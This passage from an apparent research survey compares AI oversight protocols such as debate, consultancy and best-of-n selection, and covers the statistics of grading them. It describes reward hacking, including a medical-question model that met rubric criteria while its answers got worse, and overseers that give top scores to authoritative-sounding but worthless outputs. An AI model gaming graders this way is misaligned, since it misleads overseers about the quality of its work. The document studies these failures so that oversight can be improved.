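The choice of measure became an issue in Elasky and colleagues' study of debate, in which a weaker model judged a stronger model's programs and solutions to grid puzzles. The answers were free-form, but each was labeled either correct or incorrect, so a puzzle solution with one wrong square counted as incorrect. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer, while in debate a second copy of that model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer.

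The table shows how many percentage points debate gained over consultancy. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | +13.1 | +10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | +14.3 | +7.6 |
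| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | −0.7 | +0.6 |

The paper originally relied on macro-F1, partly because consultancy made judges more likely to accept any answer. In an online discussion, a reader objected that the macro-F1 of random guessing depends on how often the judge accepts answers. If half the answers are correct, a judge that accepts half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of about 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random gets about 0.40. Debate could therefore seem to help just by making judges accept fewer answers.

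The researchers accepted the objection to the measure but found that it didn't explain the result. For the larger Qwen pair, they calculated the macro-F1 of random judges that said "correct" as often as the real ones did. It was 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about 1 point, while the actual gain was 14 points. They also recalculated the results with balanced accuracy and Youden's J, which random guessing can't raise, and the same three pairings came out ahead.

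Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one failure with the gpt-oss pair, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result for an input of zero, but the judge dismissed this by citing a special case that the program didn't contain. The study covered only five pairings, so the two conditions are a plausible explanation rather than an established rule.

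The size of the gain also depends on how well the judge does without a critic. With simpler instructions for the judge, the larger Qwen pair's gain fell from 14 points to 7.3. With the original instructions and a stronger judge, it fell to 3.3. In both cases debate scored about the same as before, and the gain shrank because consultancy improved.

Elasky and colleagues haven't yet tested whether debate helps with partly correct work. They ran pilot debates on mathematics problems marked by the final answer alone. Models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could expose a bad step without showing that the answer was wrong. The researchers plan to use mathematics problems graded with rubrics, where each step can earn or lose marks.

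## Accuracy on the highest-scoring outputs

A pass mark doesn't distinguish between the outputs above it, but people often use only the best one. Suppose overseers A and B from the opening example are each asked to choose the best of the ten answers. A chooses the one the expert graded 9. B swapped the 7 and the 9, so it chooses the one the expert graded 7. A makes the better choice, even though none of its grades match the expert's exactly and 80% of B's do.

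### Why high scores matter most

In best-of-*n* selection, a model writes *n* answers to the same request, the overseer scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. An experimenter can study every value of *n* with a single pool of *N* scored answers, by calculating how often each would win. If the *n* answers come from the pool at random, with repeats allowed, the answer ranked *i*th from the bottom wins with probability

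(*i*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no drawn answer ranks above this one, and the second is the chance that every drawn answer ranks below it. With five draws from a pool of ten, the top answer wins 41% of the time, and one of the bottom five wins 3% of the time.

The table shows the average expert grade of the answer each overseer would choose.

| Answers drawn (*n*) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 20 | No limit |
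|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 4.5 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Overseer B | 4.5 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

B's choices improve until *n* reaches about 8 and then get worse, even though the score B gives the chosen answer keeps rising towards 9. This is over-optimisation, in which stronger selection on an imperfect score raises the score but lowers the quality of the chosen answer.

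Reinforcement learning also favours high scores. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the standard result that training ideally multiplies each output's original probability by e^(*r*/β) and then rescales. Here *r* is the output's score and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the highest-scoring tenth of outputs ends up with 63% of the probability. Choosing the best of nine outputs favours high scores about as strongly.

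### Restricted range

As with the near-perfect scripts described earlier, correlations usually fall among the best outputs because these differ less in quality. To estimate the size of the drop, suppose quality *q* and the overseer's score *s* are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Then

*s* = ρ*q* + error

where the error has a variance of 1 − ρ² and is unrelated to quality. If quality has a variance of *v* within some group of outputs, the correlation in that group is

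ρ√*v* / √(ρ²*v* + 1 − ρ²)

For the top tenth by true quality, the cutoff *z* is 1.28 and the average quality *m* above it is 1.755, so *v* = 1 + *zm* − *m*² ≈ 0.17. An overall correlation of 0.8 then falls within this group to 0.8 × 0.41/√(0.64 × 0.17 + 0.36) ≈ 0.48.

| All outputs | Top half | Top tenth | Top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

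The overseer's errors are the same size across the full range of outputs, so a correlation of 0.48 in the top tenth is not evidence that excellent work is harder for it to judge, though a correlation of 0.2 might be. Noise in the expert's grades would lower the correlation further.

### The expert's best outputs and the overseer's

"The best outputs" can mean those the expert grades highest or those the overseer scores highest, and a test on one group can miss failures in the other. Suppose an overseer matches the expert exactly on 990 of 1,000 reports but gives its highest score to the other ten, which sound authoritative but are worthless. It makes no mistakes on the expert's top hundred reports, but its own top ten are all worthless. A report drawn at random has a 1% chance of being worthless. If the overseer picks the best of several random reports, the chance that its pick is worthless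 rises to about 10% with ten reports and 63% with a hundred.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model trained on medical questions. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model had learnt to meet the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

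Four measures cover both groups:

| Measure | Definition | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy among the expert's best | Share of pairs in the expert's top *k* that the overseer orders correctly (*k* = 3) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Top-*k* precision | Share of the overseer's top *k* that are also in the expert's top *k* (*k* = 3) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Regret | Highest expert grade available, minus the expert grade of the chosen output | 0 | 2 |
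| Expert grade as *n* grows | Average expert grade of the output chosen from *n* | Rises to 9 | Peaks at 7.4, falls to 7 |

Top-*k* precision suits an overseer who draws up a shortlist for an expert, since the order within the shortlist doesn't matter. Regret suits an overseer who makes the final choice. The last measure is the most informative for training because it shows how hard an experimenter can optimise before the overseer's errors dominate the results.

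### How over-optimisation depends on the data

Developers often train a reward model to predict people's preferences and then use it to score outputs instead of asking people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a language model is optimised against such scores. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model to supply the preferences. They trained other reward models on these preferences and optimised against those models, using both best-of-*n* selection and reinforcement learning. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

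Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much extra preference data helps. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then used them to select the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold score reached grew roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain were strictly proportional to that quantity, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would multiply the gain by only 1.4.

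The exact formula is uncertain. For the smallest reward model, log *M* fitted almost as well as its square root, and slightly better when the preferences were noisy. Under either formula, the returns diminish steeply, at least for the comparisons between ordinary responses that Aouad and colleagues used.

### Ye and Benton's training experiments

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested over-optimisation on tasks with no answer key. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment for each. Larger Claude models stood in for experts, writing a detailed critique of each output and scoring it from 0 to 100.

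Training directly on the expert scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the ceiling, although they had to choose when to stop because the outputs eventually became repetitive. They then used the model in training as its own grader, with the expert's grading instructions. The expert score rose and then fell within a few hundred steps. At the last checkpoint before the fall, which they needed the expert scores to identify, training with this weak grader had recovered 8% of the gap to the ceiling for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for research plans (about 7 points).

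Ye and Benton next tried repeated expert feedback. They trained the model against the weak grader, collected new expert critiques of the model's latest outputs, used those critiques to update the grader, and continued training.

| Way of updating the grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| None (weak grader alone) | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric written from expert critiques | Up to 35% | About 35% |
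| Fine-tuning on expert critiques, less data | About 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on expert critiques, more data | 100% | 100% |

Rewriting the rubric helped little after the first round, and for research plans it did no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Fine-tuning worked much better, and it still used fewer expert grades than direct training, about a third as many for the full recovery on stories and a tenth as many on research plans. The written critiques were essential, because when Ye and Benton trained a story grader only on the numerical scores, over-optimisation set in within 200 steps every time.

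They also restarted training from the original story model, using graders from different rounds. The graders all agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the original model's. But training with the first-round grader, which had learnt only from the original model's stories, didn't recover the full gap, while training with the second- and third-round graders did. Testing the graders only on ordinary outputs would not have revealed this difference.

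#### Predicting success from advantage correlation

Ye and Benton looked for a way to predict whether a grader would be useful that took fewer resources. For each prompt, they took several outputs and subtracted the average score from each output's score to get its advantage. They then correlated the weak grader's advantages with the expert's within each prompt and averaged the correlations across prompts. Like the within-task correlations described earlier, this measure doesn't depend on how hard the prompts are.

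Among graders built in the same way, those with higher correlations usually led to better training results. Correlation was less reliable for comparing graders built in different ways. Giving the grader a few worked examples could produce a high correlation, but over-optimisation then began sooner than with a rubric. The expert score also sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive. A related estimate of the change in the expert score at each training step was nearly always positive, even while that score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that this is because stories could suddenly become incoherent or far too long.

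Advantage correlation describes the outputs a model produces now, but training success also depends on the outputs it will produce later. Measuring it cleanly also required around a thousand expert grades. The study covered two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and used no human graders.

#### Noise in the best grade

When the expert model graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. This noise hardly affects an average over 150 stories, but it can badly distort regret. Suppose ten stories are equally good and each gets one grade with a standard deviation of 4.5. The highest grade will be about 7 points above the average by luck, so an overseer who picks a story at random will seem to have a regret of about 7. The experimenter can avoid this by collecting two grades for each story, using the first to identify the best story and the second to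 calculate the regret.

### Best-of-*n* selection in debate

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-*n* selection to test debate protocols without training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The team could then calculate what would happen if the solver chose the solution with the highest score, the critic chose the critique that lowered that score most, or both.

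The main results come from ten competitive programming questions. When the solver optimised against the judge alone, the judge's scores rose but a smaller share of the chosen solutions were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference overall. It helped on five questions, where stronger critics could work out an input that broke the program, but hurt on another, where even the strongest critique failed to find one.

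Ten questions is a very small sample, and strong selection makes the estimates noisier. When the best of 20 solutions is chosen from a pool of 50, it is one of the pool's five highest-scoring solutions 88% of the time, so about 50 solutions, five per question, largely determine the overall result. The team had also picked questions that the model usually got wrong, though 30 random questions across three types of task showed similar trends.

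The results also varied by task. Selecting against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on visual puzzles, while the rebuttal lowered accuracy on formal proofs. The solutions here were either right or wrong, but the method would work equally well with expert grades. Generating the debates cost about $500 per question, but an expert would need to grade only the 50 solutions, because the critiques and rebuttals only affect which solution wins.

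### Rubrics for the best responses

Zhang and colleagues argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring responses. In their model, if an overseer ranks the top tenth of responses in reverse order, optimising hard for its scores leads to responses at the 90th percentile instead of the best ones. If it reverses the top half, optimisation leads to median responses. But the model assumes that scores depend only on true quality, so it can't represent an overseer that is fooled by some worthless reports and rejects others.

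They tested the idea with rubrics. A language model compared two strong responses to a prompt and added rubric criteria that distinguished them. For one medical question, the new criterion was whether the response recommended urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the rubric scores and measured how often the trained model beat a stronger version of the model.

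| How the rubric was made | Accuracy on stronger responses | Accuracy on weaker responses | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair of good responses | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair of excellent responses | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs of excellent responses | **49.2%** | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
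| Four pairs, more varied | 47.9% | **69.8%** | **34.4%** | **49.6%** |

Accuracy is the share of response pairs on which the rubric agreed with the reference judge. Ties counted as wrong, so 40% accuracy isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The rubric made from one excellent pair gave better training results than the rubric made from one good pair, even though it was less accurate on weaker responses, which supports the theory. But the rubric that worked best in training was slightly less accurate on stronger responses than the runner-up, though with 1,000 prompts that gap could be due to chance.

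GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both to avoid a mismatch. The trained models' scores on separate health and finance benchmarks also rose, so the gains probably don't just reflect GPT-4.1's biases.

### Whether benchmarks predict training results

If the top outputs matter most, a reward model's average accuracy should be a poor predictor of its usefulness in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive relationship between the two. Later studies suggest that a reward model's usefulness for selecting outputs is easier to predict than its usefulness in training.

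In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 selection. Malik and colleagues also trained language models with 17 of the reward models. Low-scoring reward models tended to give poor results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 all did about equally well. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they derived from a different base model than the language model being trained.

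Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judges with nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks. The model trained with Qwen3-14B as its judge kept improving, while the performance of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A judge that prefers the right answer because it has bullet points will reward bullet points in training. The paper found that a score requiring both the right verdict and the right reason predicted training results much better than accuracy did. However, Gemini 3 Pro both supplied the reference reasons and decided which reasons matched them.

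The choice of statistic affects these comparisons too. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its ranking of reward models with their ranking after reinforcement learning. The agreement is 0.93 on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top places, but only 0.37 on the Spearman correlation. NDCG can be fairly high even when two rankings are almost uncorrelated, as with another benchmark that scored 0.66 with a Spearman correlation of 0.03. The published Spearman values are also consistent with a ranking of just six reward models, so even large differences may not be reliable.

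### Scores for poor outputs

Training also needs accurate scores for poor outputs, particularly at the start, when a model may produce little else. In a single step of Ye and Benton's training method, an output 10 points below its group's average changes the model about as much as one 10 points above. High scores dominate only after many steps, as the effects compound.

Suppose an overseer ranks the top tenth of outputs correctly and the rest in reverse. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, a model trained with light optimisation (β = 0.1) would beat the original 64% of the time, compared with 90% under a perfect overseer. With stronger optimisation (β = 0.03), the figures are 94% and 97%. Accuracy on the top outputs is therefore nearly sufficient when optimisation is stronger, but only if the model already produces enough excellent outputs for training to find them.

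The most dangerous errors are high scores for poor outputs, like the reports that sound authoritative but are worthless. Giving a 9 to an output that deserves a 2 can ruin the training, while giving it a 3 does little damage. A test should therefore include the outputs the overseer scored highest, those the expert graded highest and some ordinary ones, with separate results for each group.

### The cost of grading rare excellent outputs

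Checking the outputs that the overseer scores highest takes little grading. When the overseer picks the best of 20 outputs drawn with replacement from a pool of 50, grading its five highest-scoring outputs in the pool for each task covers 88% of its picks. Finding excellent outputs takes much more grading. To collect 30 outputs from the top 1% in quality, an expert would have to grade about 3,000 chosen at random, which would take about 3,000 hours at an hour each.

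Letting the overseer screen the outputs first saves most of that time. If its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, the 300 outputs it scores highest will contain about 27 of the best 30. The missing three are excellent outputs that it badly underrated, so leaving them out makes the overseer look better than it is. Adding a random sample of the other 2,700 would correct this on average, but any single estimate would be imprecise, because a sample of 300 would probably contain none of the three.

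Zhang and colleagues got their excellent responses from stronger models. Those responses may differ in style from the outputs the overseer will judge. Stronger models also won't be available when the AI being overseen is the most capable one. In that case, experts could improve some of its best outputs by hand and test whether the overseer prefers the improved versions.

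## Comparing oversight protocols statistically

Expert grades are slow and expensive to collect, so an experimenter comparing two oversight protocols should work out beforehand how many are needed to distinguish a real difference from chance. Grading outputs on a scale, instead of as right or wrong, can raise or lower that number, depending mainly on how reliable the experts are.

### Sample size with and without grades

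Suppose overseers judge correctly 70% of the time after an ordinary conversation with the AI and 80% of the time after a debate. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. With an answer key, the number of judgements required per protocol is

*n* = (1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The answer is about 293.

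Now suppose that experts grade how good each judgement is. If the quality of judgements follows a normal distribution, and a judgement counts as correct when its quality is above some cutoff, then 70% accuracy puts the average quality 0.52 standard deviations above the cutoff and 80% accuracy puts it 0.84 above. The protocols therefore differ by *d* = 0.32 standard deviations, and the number of judgements required is

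*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / (*d*²*r*)

where *r* is the reliability of the grades.

| Reference | Judgements per protocol |
|---|---|
| Undisputed answer key | 293 |
| Grades with reliability 1 | 156 |
| Grades with reliability 0.8 | 195 |
| Grades with reliability 0.6 | 260 |
| Grades with reliability 0.4 | 390 |

The advantage of grading disappears at a reliability of about 0.53. On one of Sunkavalli's essay sets, two trained human graders' scores correlated at 0.62, so a single expert's grades might offer very little advantage.

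But partly correct work has no undisputed answer key. If the experimenter gets right-or-wrong labels by applying a cutoff to grades with a reliability of 0.6, the number of judgements needed rises from 260 to about 450, because the labels contain the noise in the experts' grades and the cutoff discards information. For such work, keeping the grades is better at any reliability.

These figures are based on the assumptions that quality has the same spread under both protocols and that debate improves every judgement by the same amount. They would change if debate improved only the worst judgements. They also depend on grading noise being random and unrelated to the protocol, and on the judgements being independent, which they rarely are.

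### How average grades can mislead

Grades are ordinal, meaning that a 5 is better than a 4 and a 4 is better than a 3, but the steps may not be equal. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article analysing ordinal data had treated the numbers as ordinary measurements. They showed that doing so can hide a real difference, produce a false one or reverse the direction of one.

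In the made-up example below, experts grade verdicts from 1 to 5. An expert gives a 5 if the verdict's quality is above 4.5, a 4 if it is between 3.5 and 4.5, and so on.

| Protocol | Average quality | Standard deviation of quality | Average grade | Error when compared with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 4.5 | 1 | 4.32 | |
| Debate | 4.5 | 2 | 3.97 | Invents a difference |
| Critique | 4.9 | 2 | 4.18 | Reverses a difference |
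| Checklist | 5.2 | 2 | 4.32 | Misses a difference |

The checklist produces more excellent verdicts than conversation does (64% get a 5, against 50%) but also more bad ones (9% get a 1 or 2, against 2%). The bad verdicts lower the average grade, but the best ones can't raise it as much because the scale stops at 5. Averaging several such grades doesn't solve this problem, according to Liddell and Kruschke.

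Whether the checklist is better depends on the purpose. If quality beyond a 5 has no practical value, the equal averages are a fair summary. The underlying scale is also an assumption, since nobody observes it directly. An experimenter should at least check how often each grade occurs under each protocol, particularly if many grades are at one end of the scale.

### A model for ordinal grades

The usual alternative to averaging is a cumulative ordinal model. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on such models for psychologists, and Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use them to check automated graders. For comparing two protocols, the model could be

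ln(P(grade ≤ *k*) / P(grade > *k*)) = *c*ₖ − (β*x* + *u* + *bx* + *v* + *w*)

where *x* is 1 for debate and 0 for conversation, and

- *c*ₖ is the cutpoint between grade *k* and the next one up, which the model estimates, so the steps needn't be equal;
- β is the average effect of debate, which is what the experiment is about;
- *u* is the effect of the particular output, since some are easier to judge;
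- *b* is the extra benefit or harm of debate for that output;
- *v* is the effect of the overseer, since some people judge better than others;
- *w* is the effect of the expert grader, who may be lenient or harsh, as in a Rasch model.

If β is 0.7, debate multiplies the odds that a verdict gets at least a given grade by e^0.7, or about 2. If 30% of verdicts got at least a 4 without debate, about 46% will with it. If 60% got at least a 3, about 75% will.

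β is a fixed effect, meaning a single number that the experimenter wants to know. The other four effects are random. The model treats the outputs, overseers and graders in the experiment as samples from larger groups, and estimates how much each group varies. An overseer with only a few judgements gets an estimate closer to the group average, which prevents the model from reading too much into a lucky streak.

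An experimenter needs *b* when several overseers judge the same output under both protocols and the conclusion should apply to new outputs. A protocol's benefit can vary a great deal between outputs. In Arcadia Alignment's debates, stronger critiques helped on five programming questions and hurt on another. If β is 0.7 and the standard deviation of *b* is also 0.7, the standard error of β with ten outputs can't fall below 0.7/√10, or 0.22, even with thousands of overseers. The 95% interval would then run from about 0.2 to 1.2, so debate might raise the odds by a fifth or more than triple them. Leaving out *b* would give a much narrower interval as overseers were added, but that interval would apply only to those ten outputs.

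If each output appears under only one protocol, the data can't separate *b* from *u*, so the output effect covers both. When overseers use both protocols, the model also needs a term for how much each overseer benefits, for the same reason.

This version still assumes both protocols have the same spread of quality, so it would also produce a false difference between conversation and debate in the table above. The experimenter can let the spread differ by protocol. *Ordinal Regression as a Model for Signal Detection* (2022) explains how to do this, and notes that equal spread is almost never realistic in memory experiments that use similar models.

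### Judgements that come in clusters

Judgements by the same overseer tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between overseers. If each overseer makes *m* judgements under one protocol, the equivalent number of independent judgements is the total number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, the same correction used for criteria within an output.

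With 20 overseers making 20 judgements each and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 400 judgements are equivalent to about 138 independent ones. That is fewer than the 156 needed even with perfect grades. Adding more judgements per overseer soon stops helping, because no overseer can contribute the equivalent of more than 1/ρ independent judgements, which is 10 here. Recruiting 80 overseers for five judgements each would be better, since it gives the equivalent of about 286.

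The correlation between one person's answers can also depend on the protocol. In the study by Recchia and colleagues where each person answered 48 questions, chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The ten people who saw no AI answer had a standard deviation of 12, which implies a ρ of about 0.05 and makes their 480 answers about as informative as 137 independent answers. Those who saw only GPT-4's answer had a standard deviation of 4, so there is no sign of clustering by person. If they relied on GPT-4, their answers would be clustered by question instead, because different people would tend to give the same answer to the same question.

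*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) showed how much clustering can affect standard errors in AI benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points for an Anthropic model, while allowing for the shared passages gave 1.34. The test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

Miller's formulas rely on large samples. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, that the formulas are unreliable for expensive tests with fewer than about 20 or 30 results per group. They recommend Bayesian models with random effects, which combine the data with stated assumptions about plausible values. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all questions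 is 78%, close to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions. Their model estimates overall performance at about 65%, halfway between the two scores. This estimate makes sense if both subjects matter equally, which the experimenter has to decide.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares these models with three other methods. On a test of AI agents, the models' estimate of the effect of reasoning effort was a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as the estimate from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. The paper's models come with the HiBayES software, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

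A rule suggested by Luettgau and colleagues is risky for small experiments. It treats two systems as equivalent if the narrower 95% interval lies entirely inside the wider one. If overseers get 70 of 100 judgements right with one protocol and 6 of 10 right with another, the intervals are roughly 60% to 78% and 31% to 83%. The rule would call the protocols equivalent, although the second could easily be 30 points worse. Dubois and colleagues describe a safer approach, in which the experimenter decides in advance what range of differences would be too small to matter and claims equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference lies within that range.

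### Pairing and carry-over

Using the same outputs for both protocols usually makes a comparison more precise, because easy and hard outputs affect both averages equally. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

where the correlation is between the two protocols' scores on the same output. If the correlation is 0.5 and the standard errors are equal, pairing halves the variance. Perfect grades would then require 78 outputs, each judged once under each protocol, instead of 156 separate outputs per protocol.

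A different overseer should judge each copy of an output, because someone who has found the wrong constant in a pendulum answer during a debate will remember it when judging the same answer alone. Overseers can still use both protocols on different outputs, as in Bowman and colleagues' experiment.

But people also learn general lessons. After watching several debates, an overseer might start checking constants and keep doing so without the debaters. Suppose debate raises an overseer's score from 5 to 6, practice adds 0.5 to whatever they do second, and having seen debates adds another 0.6 to later work without one.

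| Order | Conversation | Debate | Apparent benefit of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation first | 5.0 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| Debate first | 6.1 | 6.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | | | +0.7 |

Having half the overseers use the protocols in each order cancels the effect of practice, but the carry-over still reduces the apparent benefit from 1 to 0.7. Comparing only the first sessions gives the correct answer of 1, but loses the precision gained by using each overseer twice. If the protocol is likely to teach people something, assigning each overseer to one protocol and pairing only the outputs is safer.

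No simple formula gives the statistical power of an experiment that combines ordinal grades, repeated overseers and shared outputs. The experimenter can instead estimate power by simulating the experiment many times, using variances from a small pilot, and analysing each simulated dataset exactly as planned. The estimated power is the share of datasets in which the analysis detects the difference between protocols.

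### Leniency, discrimination and noise

A protocol can bring an overseer's scores closer to the experts' without improving the overseer's judgement. To check for this, the experimenter can fit a regression for each protocol:

overseer's score = *a* + *b* × (expert grade − average expert grade) + error

Here *a* is the score the overseer gives an average output, so a higher *a* means more leniency. The slope *b* measures discrimination, which is how much the score rises when the output is one point better. The standard deviation of the error, *s*, measures noise.

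In the next example, the expert grades are free of error, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Without help, the overseer is one point too harsh on average. Each protocol changes one thing.

| Protocol | *a* | *b* | *s* | Root-mean-square error | Correlation with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.06 | 0.55 |
| More lenient | 6 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 0.55 |
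| Better discrimination | 5 | 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| Less noise | 5 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.70 | 0.73 |

The lenient protocol reduces the error more than the one that improves discrimination, but it doesn't make the overseer any better at telling good work from bad. The experimenter could have got the same improvement by adding a point to every score. Only the last two protocols improve judgement, and they improve it equally as measured by correlation, because *b*/*s* is the same for both. A steeper slope isn't enough on its own, because if an overseer just uses more of the scale, *b* and *s* rise together and the ranking of outputs is no more accurate.

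Pass-or-fail verdicts allow a similar analysis. *Bayesian Estimation of Signal Detection Models* (2017) describes the regression

P(pass) = Φ(β₀ + β₁ × *g*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and *g* is 1 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones. β₀ measures leniency and β₁ measures discrimination. Suppose an unaided overseer passes 80% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, which gives a β₁ of 1.1. One protocol changes these rates to 69% and 27%, so β₁ is still 1.1 and the overseer has only become stricter. If 70% of the outputs are bad, accuracy nevertheless rises from 66% to 72%. Another protocol keeps the 80% and lowers the 40% to 27%, which raises β₁ to about 1.5.

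Noise in the expert grades shrinks the regression slope, multiplying it by the reliability of those grades. With a reliability of 0.6, slopes of 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.30 and 0.48. Some of the true variation in quality also ends up in the error term, especially when the slope is steep. If true quality has a standard deviation of 2, the noise estimate rises from 1.50 to 1.63 for the unaided overseer (slope 0.5) and to 1.81 for the one with better discrimination (slope 0.8). A protocol that improved discrimination would therefore appear to have made the overseer noisier.

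Noise can also create a false difference in leniency if one protocol happens to get better outputs, because the flattened slope doesn't fully adjust for their quality. Using the same outputs for both protocols prevents this. Grading each output several times lets researchers estimate the noise and use the estimated true quality in the regression instead of a single grade.

### Models for other kinds of score

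Defect lists, rubrics and comparisons don't produce ordinal grades, so they require different models.

| Outcome | Suitable model |
|---|---|
| Number of confirmed defects or false alarms | Poisson or negative binomial regression for counts |
| Number of rubric criteria met, out of a fixed total | Beta-binomial regression |
| Which of two outputs an expert prefers | Bradley-Terry model with random effects |

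The Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its average. False alarms often vary more than that, because some overseers criticise everything. If the average is 4 and the variance is 12, a Poisson model gives intervals too narrow by a factor of √3. The negative binomial model estimates the extra variation. When the defect list is fixed, the experimenter can also use logistic regression to model whether the overseer found each defect, with a random effect for how hard each one is to find.

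Rubric fractions have the same problem, because marks on the same output are correlated. The standard deviation of the fraction of *m* criteria met is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m*)

where *p* is the average fraction and ρ is the correlation between criteria in the same output. With 12 criteria and an average of 60%, independent marks would give a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. A ρ of 0.3 raises it to 29. The beta-binomial model estimates this correlation, but it suits only criteria with equal points. For weighted rubrics, the experimenter can model each criterion separately or analyse the total score.

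*Don't Pass@k* (2025) offers a simple method for scores that take a few fixed values. It counts how often each value occurs and adds a prior count to each. Suppose that out of ten answers, two score 0, five score 0.5 and three score 1. Adding one to each count gives 3, 6 and 4, so the estimated average is 0.54, compared with 0.55 from the raw scores. The method also gives an interval for the average, however many points each category is worth. The paper recommends claiming a difference only when two intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than a 5% test. In an experiment designed to have 80% power with a 5% test, that rule would detect the difference only about 51% of the time.

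For comparisons between two teams' finished work, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

ln(P(debate team wins) / P(conversation team wins)) = β + *u* + *w*

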